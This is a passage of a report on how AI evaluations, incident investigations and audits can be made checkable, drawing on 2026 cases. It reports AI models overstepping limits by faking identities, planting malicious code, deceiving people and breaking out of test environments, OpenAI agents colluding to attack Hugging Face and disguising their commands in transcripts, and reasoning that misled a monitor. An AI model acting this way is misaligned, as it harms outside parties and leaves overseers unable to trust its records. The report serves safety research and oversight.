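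A model that carries on for ten actions might still stop later. If each further block of ten actions gave it an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would have a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions and a 94% chance within 500. If the decisions are strongly related, a model that doesn't stop at first may never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth. Longer continuations could help settle this, but they would depend on more invented tool results.

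Replacing the real company's name with a fictional one cut the stopping rate to zero, which suggests that signs of a real target had contributed to the model's decision to stop. The zero could also be due to chance, because even 50 continuations would include no stops about 6% of the time if the true rate were 5.5%. The effect was much clearer when the researchers instead started the model's reasoning with a statement that the situation was real, and the model backed off every time.

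The researchers also changed the instructions, giving the model a command for ending the task if the environment had failed and promising no penalty for using it with a valid reason. In every continuation, the model then gave up within four turns of discovering that its assigned target was down. Much of the trouble in this incident may therefore have come from a harness that gave the model an impossible task and no approved way to end it.

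### Rebuilding the scenario from the start

Resampling from the middle of an incident can't show how often a model would get into that situation on its own. The results are even harder to interpret when a different model continues the transcript, because that model inherits actions it might never have taken. Anthropic tried this with two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Both usually behaved better than the original models, with one exception. When continuing the research model's transcript from the point where that model began to engage neighbouring systems, Opus 5 almost never backed off, while Mythos 5.1 did so about 75% of the time.

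The company therefore built new exercises and ran them from the beginning. An AI auditor simulated a realistic internet and gave each model a task it could solve only by going outside the permitted systems. The researchers counted a run as severely harmful if the model faked an identity, planted malicious software, deceived a person or broke into a third party's system.

Mythos 5 did at least one of these things in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. If the runs were independent, the 95% range for Mythos 5 would be about 75% to 88%, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The older Opus 4.6 and 4.7 had lower rates than Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, at 21% and 22%, and Sonnet 5's rate was 12%.

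In every severely harmful run, the model said that some part of the situation was fake. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the rest, it accepted that the computers were real but described the people or organisations it met as bots or actors. Unlike in the original incidents, a model that called the setting simulated was right, so the test can't show whether it would have held back if the same things had been real.

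Another exercise tested whether models would try to get past the limits of their test environment during ordinary programming work. Mythos 5 tried in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic's published results show a higher rate, 70%, for the older Sonnet 4.6, although Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the model most likely to do this. Mythos 5 therefore looks like an outlier only in the hacking exercise.

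The company also built a simplified version of the OpenAI incident. None of the eight standard Claude models attacked the simulated victim. The positive control, a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained in ways that encourage cheating for reward, attacked the victim in 38% of runs.

A separate incident has led to a dispute over what such comparisons mean. In July, Mythos 5 used fake identities to submit malicious code to a public project during tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), according to Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026). AISI had deliberately given the model internet access. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested, but disagree about whether newer models did better because of improved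 training or because they were aware of being tested.

Anthropic's rebuilt hacking exercise gives some support to the first explanation. The newer models concluded less often than Mythos 5 that they were in a simulation, and were less likely to do severe harm even when they concluded this. But they may have suspected that their conduct was being tested without writing it down, and more runs wouldn't show whether they had.

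### One in 69 million or four in five?

Seven runs among 481 million transcripts is about one in 69 million. In the rebuilt scenario, Mythos 5 caused severe harm about 80% of the time. Neither figure measures the risk that a Claude model will attack an outsider in everyday use.

The low figure depends heavily on which transcripts are counted. Seven incident runs among the 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access is about one in 1.3 million. The six runs that Anthropic knew about in July, among the 141,006 transcripts it first reviewed, come to one in 23,500, nearly 3,000 times the rate for the full collection of 481 million. Many transcripts in the full collection came from settings where a model had no opportunity to attack anyone, and counting them makes the behaviour look rarer without making any model safer. The seven runs came from four different models, and only one was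 a run of Mythos 5.

The high figure applies to a situation the company built because similar conditions had already led to harm. The auditor was also trying to draw out bad behaviour, so Anthropic thinks the rates are probably higher than a fixed environment would produce.

The risk from situations like the one in the exercise is:

Pr(harm in such a situation) = Pr(situation arises) × Pr(harm | situation)

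Suppose the second factor really is 80%. If the situation arises once in every ten million uses, this kind of harm will occur about eight times in 100 million uses. If it arises once in every 100,000 uses, the harm will occur about 800 times. Anthropic says it doesn't know how often the necessary conditions arise in deployment, and neither the search nor the exercise measured this.

The products also have safeguards that the tests lacked. According to Anthropic, the filters on its newest public models would have blocked the three incidents it studied closely. It considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use because nobody is asking Claude to carry out a cyberattack. That judgement calls for some caution, since models in the programming exercise crossed boundaries without being told to hack.

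### Outside investigators and a model they couldn't run

Almost all of this evidence comes from the company that made the models. Anthropic released the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can dispute the company's interpretation of that run, but repeating the experiments also requires access to the model. In September, Anthropic announced an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents. METR would have access to transcripts from outside the incident period and to employees, who could share confidential information. The agreement initially ran for eight weeks, and the two sides could extend it.

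METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December 2026. Its later publications about Anthropic deal with other matters. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relies only on the company's August risk report. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) concerns the speed of research, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence in it that METR had found most informative. Similar redactions in the incident report would leave readers with METR's conclusions but few of the records needed to check them.

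METR had already investigated the OpenAI incident, with much less complete evidence. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,200 agents that found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files.

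OpenAI supplied a fuller set of transcripts after the investigators pointed out what was missing, but it still omitted a small fraction of the agents' activity. There was too much material for three people to read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

Some of the records were also false. In roughly 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, an agent made it look as if it had run a different command. All the cases METR saw were small in scale. Signing these transcripts or putting them in a hash chain would only have preserved the false entries. The remedy is a second record of what the agent's commands did, kept by a system the agent can't alter.

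The investigators also couldn't run the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident and withdrawn it from research use. This was an understandable safety precaution, but it ruled out the kind of experiments that Anthropic had done. The investigators could read an agent's reasons for joining the attack, but they couldn't restore its transcript, change one message and see how often it would still join. The inquiry therefore produced detailed occurrence claims but could not measure how readily the main model would join such an attack again.

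Confidentiality also limited what readers could check. OpenAI allowed METR to publish only thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, so METR paraphrased others. A paraphrase can convey what an agent decided, but it is poor evidence of whether the agent was sincere, mistaken or making excuses.

### What investigators need saved

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. They would also need complete transcripts or environments, interviews with staff, and a way to search the training data for similar incidents.

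The 2026 cases suggest a more detailed list.

| What to save | Why it mattered in 2026 |
|---|---|
| The exact text the model received at every step, including any summary that replaced earlier text | Mythos 5 acknowledged real-world effects in almost no answers late in its run, then in about 40% just after the second time the system condensed its context |
| Actions and tool results, stored so that reviewers can read them without the model's reasoning | The reasoning misled a monitor that flagged many more actions without it |
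| An independent log of the commands that ran | Some OpenAI agents disguised commands in their own transcripts |
| The harness, its settings and its error logs | The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task eight times, but a fault in the harness kept the command from working |
| Copies of the test machines, with their network settings and timed events | The research model began looking elsewhere after the environment automatically shut down its target |
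| The weights of each model involved, including unreleased versions | Anthropic could resample the research model, while METR could not run the main OpenAI model |
| The edits, grading instructions and number of runs behind each re-run result | Two experiments from the same point in the Mythos 5 transcript gave rates of about 45% and 77% |

Versions saved during training are also useful because they let a company re-run part of the training itself. Anthropic went back to a version of Mythos 5 from midway through one stage of its training and continued with more exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. The new model averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. Anthropic had left early versions of such exercises out of the released model's training, partly because it feared they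 made the model lazy, and now considers that a mistake. The experiment identifies a change that reduces the biased reasoning, but doesn't explain where it originally came from.

Saving all this is risky because an agent's transcript may contain private messages, passwords or a user's browsing history, and a copy of a compromised machine may contain a victim's data. This is one reason public incident databases rarely have enough detail for anyone to reproduce an incident. A company can keep the full record under restricted access and publish an edited one. Anthropic did something similar in July, when it decided to release one lightly redacted transcript and withhold the others to protect the organisations affected.

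The company also has to save the material before it knows anything went wrong. If it had a policy of deleting test transcripts after six months, those from the January run would have been gone by August, whatever the law requires.

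## What should an evaluation report supply so that its claims can be checked?

Investigators can ask a company for its stored transcripts and ask to run the model again. Most people who rely on an evaluation see only the published report, often called a model card or system card, which may not include enough information to check its claims.

One report usually mixes several kinds of claim. Suppose a company writes four sentences about Model M, an invented chatbot for hospitals.

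| Sentence in the report | Kind of claim | What a reader needs to check it |
|---|---|---|
| "On March 2, we ran Model M on 200 questions about drug interactions." | Occurrence claim about the test | The exact model version, a dated log of the whole test, and a list of any other runs |
| "In one answer, it cited a journal article that does not exist." | Occurrence claim about the model | The transcript of that answer, including the full input |
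| "It scored 62%." | Occurrence claim or rate claim | The stored answers, answer key and scoring program, plus the harness, settings, number of runs and error bar |
| "It does not reveal patients' records." | Rate claim | The prompts, the number of attempts, evidence that the test could detect a leak, and an upper bound on the rate |

The third sentence could mean that Model M got 124 of the 200 questions right on March 2. A reader with the stored answers, the answer key and the scoring program can check that count without running the model. The sentence could also mean that Model M would get about 62% of similar questions right. Testing that claim requires new runs, and if the questions are independent, its 95% error bar is about 7 percentage points either way.

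Readers need the scoring program because small choices in it can greatly change the result. Singh (2026) reports in *Certifying Compressed Language Models* that changing only the rule for finding the final answer in a model's replies to school mathematics problems raised the score for the same replies from 23.2% to 56.6%.

To check a comparison of two models, readers also need each model's answers to individual questions. Singh compared two compressed versions of one model on 1,000 of these problems, and their average scores differed by only 0.58 percentage points. But only the first version was right on about 9.1% of the problems, and only the second was right on another 8.5%. Singh also examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original, and none came with the individual answers for the tasks it relied on.

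A report can also confuse solving a problem once with solving it reliably. The research organisation Epoch AI created FrontierMath, a test of very hard maths problems. *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* pools Epoch AI's runs of many models and finds that 57% of the problems were solved in at least one run. That figure counts a problem as solved even if every other run failed, so it shouldn't be read as any model's score.

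In the fourth sentence, the company claims a leak rate of zero, which runs without a leak can't establish. It could instead report how many attempts it made without a leak and the upper bound this puts on the leak rate for prompts of that kind.

### Three disputed scores

On December 20, 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved 25.2% of FrontierMath, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Most rival models had solved around 2%. After OpenAI released o3 to the public, Epoch AI tested it and, on April 18, 2025, published a score of about 10%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3*.

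Epoch, quoted in BusinessGhana, suggested that its score might differ from OpenAI's because OpenAI used a more powerful harness, allowed more computing time per answer, or tested 180 problems from an earlier version of FrontierMath, while Epoch tested 290 from a later one. For test sets of those sizes, the 95% error bars are roughly 19% to 32% for OpenAI's score and 7% to 13% for Epoch's, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested o3 before its release, wrote that the public version was a different model, tuned for chat and product use.

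OpenAI's December results had also included a lower score that matched Epoch's. Elliot Glazer, who led the FrontierMath project, wrote that the announcements of o3 and the smaller o3-mini each gave two scores, one of 10% or less and one of at least 25%. Epoch didn't know what the higher scores meant, and thought they might have involved extra tools, extreme amounts of computing or a majority vote among several answers. Glazer had the written reasoning from o3-mini's high-scoring run, but was fairly sure the public couldn't reproduce that performance.

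The main fault in the o3 case was how OpenAI described its test conditions. Nothing in Epoch's result suggests that OpenAI made up its score, but readers could easily take 25.2% as a prediction of how the released product would perform. OpenAI needed to state in the announcement which version it had tested, in what harness, with how much compute, and with how many attempts per problem.

Readers also lacked information about OpenAI's access to the test. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* states that OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems, owned them, and had access to the solutions. The exception was a set of 50 problems, still unfinished at the time, whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. This access isn't evidence that OpenAI trained o3 on the solutions. But if a company trained a model on a test's answers, a perfect log and repeated runs on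 the same problems would both confirm the inflated score. Checking for this requires problems whose answers the developer hasn't seen.

The record for Reflection 70B was faulty. In September 2024, Matt Shumer, who ran the writing-software company HyperWrite, announced the model, a modified version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, as the world's top open-source model. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, ran the published weights and found that they scored lower on the knowledge test MMLU than the unmodified Llama model. Shumer blamed a problem with the upload and gave testers access to a private API.

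Artificial Analysis got better results from the API, though still below the announced ones, and said it couldn't verify which model it was testing. Some users thought the API was passing their questions to Anthropic's Claude. Sahil Chaudhary, whose company Glaive had supplied the training data, denied serving another company's model. In October, he published evaluation code and a post-mortem, which reported that a bug had inflated two mathematics scores. Correcting it lowered one score from 79.7% to 70.8% and the other from 99.2% to 95.2%.

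The failed attempts to reproduce the results justified suspicion, but they couldn't show whether the published weights were damaged, the API was serving something else or the original scores were wrong. A fingerprint of the tested weights, published with the scores, would have let outsiders check whether they had downloaded the same file. They would still have needed evidence that the API was using those weights, and stored answers to find the scoring bug.

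The dispute over Llama 4 Maverick arose because one name covered two models. In April 2025, Meta announced the model with a second-place score of 1417 on LMArena, which ranks models by showing people two anonymous answers and asking which they prefer. Meta mentioned in the announcement that an "experimental chat version" had earned the score. The version it had released for download was a different one, and Dataconomy reports that Meta admitted promoting the other version's scores.

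LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was customised to appeal to human preferences. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons so that people could read the answers, then tested the released version, which ranked 32nd. The fault was in how the test conditions were described, because most readers assumed that the score belonged to the released model. Neither the record of the votes nor their repeatability was in dispute.

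### What the reporting standards ask for

All three disputes involved missing details that reporting standards now cover. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes 28 criteria for reports on tests of dangerous chemical and biological knowledge. A developer should report the exact model version, the active safeguards, the number of questions, the scoring method, the number of runs and the uncertainty. It should also include at least one sample question with an answer, and state what result would change its conclusion.

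The criteria apply to the report, not the quality of the test, so a report could meet all 28 while describing a poor evaluation. McCaslin and colleagues also note that outsiders may be unable to replicate an evaluation, even from a very detailed report, if the model, harness or test is private.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the criteria to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports predated the standard and were among the most detailed of their time. All three failed to meet the same seven criteria, even partly. The missing items included sample questions, full details of how the testers tried to get the best performance from the model, and concrete conditions that would disprove the conclusions.

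One of their examples shows that a test's format can hide an improvement. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which the model had to pick one correct answer. The test's developers later recommended a harder format, in which the model has to find every correct answer. In that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. OpenAI had stated which format it used, but readers also needed an explanation of how that choice might affect the comparison.

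In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (AI 800-2), draft guidance on automated tests of language models. It describes its practices as voluntary and preliminary, and covers choosing a test, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft advises evaluators to quantify uncertainty, qualify their claims and consider reporting results for individual questions. The draft treats the release of transcripts as an emerging practice.

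The Princeton researchers argue that the draft should require repeated runs of each task, instead of treating the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and precision. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time might always fail the same 30% of tasks, or it might fail different ones each time. Its average score would be the same, but a customer could avoid the failures only in the first case. In a study of 14 leading models, the researchers ran each task five times and found that accuracy had risen steadily while reliability had improved only slightly.

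They also consider transcripts essential for judging safety. On a customer-service test, transcripts showed that wrong charges and refunds were the most common rule violation across all the models, which a pass-or-fail score would not have revealed.

*Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives more detailed advice on record-keeping. The network is a group of governments that includes the US, the UK, Japan and the EU. It advises outside evaluators to keep complete logs of the tested model and any model that graded its answers. They should label practice runs and final runs, which makes it harder to present a lucky practice run as the result. They should also record which company served the model, since providers can run the same model with different context lengths or levels of compression.

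Most of the items in these documents help with both attestation and reproduction, but in different ways.

| Item | Use for attestation | Use for reproduction |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model version and provider | Identifies what produced the answers | Tells others what to run |
| Complete transcripts and grading logs | Preserve the answers and the marks they received | Let others compare old and new behaviour |
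| Commit hash, a fingerprint of the evaluation code | Identifies the code the testers used | Lets others run the same code |
| Prompts, harness, settings and safeguards | Complete the record of the test | Set the conditions for new runs |
| Number of questions and runs | Helps reveal gaps in the log | Needed to calculate the uncertainty |
| Error bars | None | Show how far a new score could differ by chance |

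Reports on tests of agents should describe the harness with particular care. In Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, changing only the harness changed scores on a widely used programming test by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), the page for the hardest part of FrontierMath, gives the prompt, the version number of each software library and a link to the code. It also records that Epoch corrected 123 problems in the three easier tiers in June 2026. A report that gives a FrontierMath score should therefore state the version of the test as well as the version of the model.

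A commit hash identifies the code but doesn't reveal edits to the log. Publishing a fingerprint of the log itself would make later edits detectable, but neither STREAM's checklist nor the international guidance includes this step.

Companies can voluntarily use the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with parts of the AI Act. According to the International Network, Appendix 3 of the code's safety and security chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that a result reflects the model rather than a mistake in the test, so the scoring bug in the Reflection case was a failure of internal validity. External validity means that the result carries over to real conditions. The announced scores for o3 and Llama 4 were poor guides to the released models, whether or not the tests were sound.

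Under the Code, companies also give the EU's AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the Office can ask for more. Random samples are better evidence than examples the company has chosen, but five are too few to find most scoring problems. If the scoring program had marked 10% of the answers wrongly, there would be a 59% chance that none of the five samples contained such an error.

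These standards help least with claims like the fourth sentence in the hospital report. The international guidance doesn't cover tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, or attempts to get around its safeguards. STREAM's first version doesn't cover such attempts either. A company could follow both and still have little guidance on how to support the claim that its chatbot doesn't reveal patients' records.

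### How an audit can produce its own result

A carefully reported audit can still be wrong because of mistakes in its software. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) describe five kinds of mistake they found in their own work checking whether safety benchmarks measure what they are supposed to. Their program edited the benchmark questions and checked whether the score changed only when it should. For example, reformatting a question shouldn't change the score, though changing its meaning often should.

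1. Some edits had no effect. The program relabelled the answer options, but the scoring code built its own copy of each question and ignored the change. This happened on every question in two benchmarks, so the audit could have reported that the models were perfectly stable.
2. The program couldn't read many of the answers. For one model and benchmark, it recognised a choice in only 44% of the replies and marked the rest wrong. A change in the score could therefore mean only that the replies had become easier or harder to read.
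3. The scoring broke the benchmark's rules. One model scored 99% on a test of social stereotypes, which looked like excellent fairness. In fact, the program was counting the stereotyped choice as correct.
4. The method for calculating error bars treated the original and edited questions as unrelated. This made the error bars unreliable.
5. The same measure had opposite meanings on different benchmarks. On a test of bias, a fair model should give the same answer when a question mentions a different demographic group. The measure gave a low score for this, as though the benchmark had failed to detect a real change.

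The study was small. It tested two open-weight models, each with about seven billion parameters, on five benchmarks, using 200 questions per benchmark, one random seed and one prompt template. It shows that these mistakes can happen, but not how common they are in other audits. None of the ten combinations of model and benchmark could have earned the highest grade in the paper's system of six checks, because the researchers hadn't fully implemented two of the checks.

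The researchers introduced one of the mistakes while fixing another. The new scoring code looked for two words among the model's 50 most likely next tokens. When it found neither, it defaulted to the more common answer. The scores looked plausible, and the researchers noticed the problem only when they inspected the probabilities behind individual answers.

A signed log of the scores would have preserved these errors, and exact replay with the same program would have reproduced them. The best way to find the errors is to save the model's answers and have someone else either score them with independently written code or read a sample by hand. Li and colleagues also want auditors to publish a history of the mistakes they found, giving for each the wrong number, the corrected number and a test that would catch it if it came back.

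### What a report may have to leave out

Publishing everything would help readers find such errors, but public questions and answers can end up in the training data of later models, which may then score well from memory. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), recommends withholding some of the questions. It adds that developers can use the published questions to generate similar ones for training, so evaluators would have to withhold a large share to reduce the risk substantially.

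A small secret test set gives imprecise results. On a set of 50 problems, like the one whose solutions OpenAI did not have access to, a score of 25% would have an error bar of about 12 percentage points either way.

In July 2026, NIST began a voluntary testing programme that uses data developers can't see in advance. It starts with image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to Defense One (2026). Keeping questions secret protects against memorisation, but it also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes in them. The 123 corrections to FrontierMath suggest that this is a serious problem, even when experts write the questions. Independent specialists could inspect a secret test under a confidentiality agreement and publish the number and kinds of errors they find.

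Some material is too dangerous to publish. A test of biological weapons knowledge may contain usable instructions, and a full account of a successful attack on a model's safeguards would help others repeat it. McCaslin and colleagues suggest blacking out the dangerous parts of a sample question while leaving enough to show how difficult it is. The developer can show other sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and include that body's statement in the report. ISED similarly recommends different versions of the report for the public, for trusted institutions and for the developer that has to fix the problem.

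Companies may also want to keep their prompts and harnesses secret from competitors. If so, an outside evaluator can repeat the test privately and publish the new score, the number of runs and any differences from the original conditions. Readers have to trust the evaluator, so they need to know who paid for the work. The evaluator should also write its own scoring program, because reusing the company's could reproduce its errors. If neither side can show the other its material, they could use a trusted execution environment of the kind described earlier.

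Readers of a redacted transcript have to trust whoever chose the cuts. The company can publish a fingerprint of the full transcript alongside the redacted one, so that a regulator who later receives the original can check that nobody has changed it. The company should add a long random number to the transcript before computing the fingerprint, and withhold that number from the public. Otherwise, someone could guess a short missing passage, such as a patient's name, and use the fingerprint to test each guess. The fingerprint can't show whether the cuts are misleading, so an independent reviewer still has to compare the two versions.

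## What can an outside auditor vouch for, and for how long?

Most people who read a company's safety claims can't search its logs or run its unreleased models, so they depend on an auditor who can. The access the company gives limits what the auditor can vouch for. How long the findings stay accurate depends largely on how the company changes the model afterwards.

### How accountants check a claim

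Financial auditors already distinguish checking a record from repeating a piece of work, and the PCAOB's *AS 1105*, a US standard on audit evidence, covers both. Suppose a company's accounts list a $10,000 sale on March 3. The auditor can inspect the invoice or ask the customer to confirm the sale, and either gives evidence of one past event. If the company also says it compares its accounts with its bank statements every month, the auditor can redo one month's comparison and see whether the result is the same, which accountants call reperformance.

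Reperformance has more in common with exact replay than with resampling. Two people who correctly compare the same accounts with the same bank statement will get the same result, so a mismatch means one of them made a mistake, whereas two runs of a language model can differ without any mistake. An AI auditor who rescores a company's stored answers is doing much the same work as the accountant, but one who collects 1,000 new answers is making a new measurement, which needs an error bar.

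Accountants also check whether the recorded transactions happened (occurrence) and whether every transaction was recorded (completeness). An example in PCAOB staff guidance describes an auditor who tests whether recorded sales occurred by comparing them with customers' payments. Because the evidence comes through the company in electronic form, the auditor also has to test whether anyone changed it. An AI auditor who gets transcripts from the company under audit has the same problem, and reading them more carefully won't reveal a transcript the company left out.

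An accountant's assurance report usually gives either reasonable or limited assurance. For reasonable assurance, which is high but not absolute, the accountant gathers enough evidence to state an opinion, such as that the accounts give a fair picture. For limited assurance, the accountant does less work and reports only that they found nothing to suggest the accounts are wrong. The value of a limited-assurance report, like that of a report of clean test runs, depends on how thorough the search was.

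### What each kind of access allows

An AI auditor's access can range from a few documents to the weights themselves.

| What the auditor gets | What the auditor can vouch for | What the auditor still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Documents only | Whether the company's conclusions follow from the evidence it describes | That the evidence exists and the description is accurate |
| Stored transcripts | What the log says the model did and, with a random sample, how often | That the log is complete and unaltered |
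| A query interface | How often the behaviour occurred in the auditor's own tests on those dates | Which model and hidden instructions produced the answers |
| A fixed model version | How often that version shows the behaviour, and whether a later test gives a similar rate | That customers get the same version in the same harness |
| The weights and interviews with staff | Which weights produced the results, and what happens without the safeguards | That staff were candid, and that customers get the same weights |

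A review of documents can more easily establish that an argument is weak than that its conclusion is true. METR (2026) found that the section on automated research in the risk report Anthropic published in February did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, METR thought that a survey of how people used the models provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and framing. Even if METR had found the argument convincing, it would have needed the survey responses to vouch for the survey's results. METR had, however, seen some of the unpublished evidence through other work with Anthropic.

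An auditor can use transcripts to estimate how often a model showed a given behaviour in the past, without running the model. If the auditor reads 3,000 transcripts chosen at random from a year's complete log and none contains the behaviour, the upper bound on its rate that year is about 0.1%. This bound assumes that the auditor would recognise the behaviour, and it is only weak evidence about next year's users.

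An auditor with a query interface can choose the questions. But a company that recognised the auditor's account could give that account a better model than customers get, so the auditor should also send some of the same questions from ordinary accounts and compare the answers.

Staff can tell an auditor about failures that outsiders wouldn't think to test for. METR (2025) relied partly on OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" in its evaluation of GPT-5. Accountants call this kind of evidence "inquiry" and don't accept it as sufficient by itself. An answer is more useful when the auditor can follow it up by checking a log or running the model.

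*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal by Miles Brundage and colleagues at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), defines four AI Assurance Levels, each giving the auditor more confidence than the one below. The lowest, limited assurance, typically takes a few weeks. The auditor uses an API to test several versions and settings of one system, and sees a small amount of non-public information. The next level, moderate assurance, takes at least several months. It adds deeper access to the system, staff interviews, records of how the company divides its computing power, samples of training and testing logs, and the ability to remove every safeguard.

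A higher assurance level doesn't guarantee the right evidence for a particular claim. An auditor at the lowest level can put a low upper bound on a behaviour's rate in a test by completing thousands of independent runs in which it never appears. An auditor who spends months reading documents and interviewing staff can't set that bound without running such a test. Neither auditor would necessarily see the log of the one conversation that a customer is complaining about. An assurance level is therefore most useful when the auditor also lists the claims it applies to and the procedure used for each.

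Some claims are too vague for an auditor to verify, even with full access. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that AI companies don't usually make structured, standardised safety claims that can be cleanly verified or falsified. Cotra also worries that the current interest in "auditing" is premature, because nobody has settled how to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. An auditor can still report what the company's tests found, but can't turn those results into a reliable probability of disaster.

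### Findings that readers can't repeat

METR had unusually deep access for its November 2026 assessment of AI research at Anthropic, but readers of the assessment had very little. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team worked at the company from August 12 to October 29, with staff time equal to roughly 2.5 full-time employees. It held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use.

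METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' capabilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times. It also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. AP (2026) summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems "around twice as quickly" as a year earlier, which left out the range and the restriction to well-specified tasks.

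The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores. According to Bot Mutiny, METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

Outsiders can't check the 1.9 estimate by testing public models, because it includes models that Anthropic hasn't released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI), points out that the public models alone could fit a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise no change in pace. The internal models' scores rule this out, so a reader who repeated the analysis with only public models could disagree with METR and be unable to find out who was right.

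Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, which did not include the benchmark index. According to Bot Mutiny, METR could not publicly describe key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, or details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic told METR it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. Anthropic had explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, so it gives evaluators deep access and has them share evidence and reasoned conclusions.

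Redactions can change what readers understand. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR used numbers in the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, but readers couldn't tell how close that estimate was to two.

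The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy defines a warning threshold partly in terms of a doubling. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models as of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from the public assessment and the policy that the threshold had probably been crossed. Cotra works at METR but had not seen the unredacted assessment, and so relied on colleagues' judgment much as other readers did.

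Readers have to trust that Anthropic gave METR accurate and representative data. They also have to trust METR's interpretation, and METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible readings. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It had similar material in 2025, when Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). An auditor who sees both versions can at least tell readers whether the missing parts matter.

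An auditor's independence is harder to judge. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment but used free tokens from the company. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Partway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion. AVERI's moderate level of assurance includes records of how a company divides its computing power.

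A second auditor with access to the same data could repeat the analysis without making the data public. Mowshowitz suggests that the US Congress should ask to see the full report. A published fingerprint would let Congress confirm that its copy matched the original, but Congress would still need the underlying data to decide whether METR was right.

### The same audit, a year later

An audit can be accurate when the auditor finishes it and out of date soon afterwards. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) tested this by running the same audit in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, with models from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek, Mistral and, from the second round, Anthropic.

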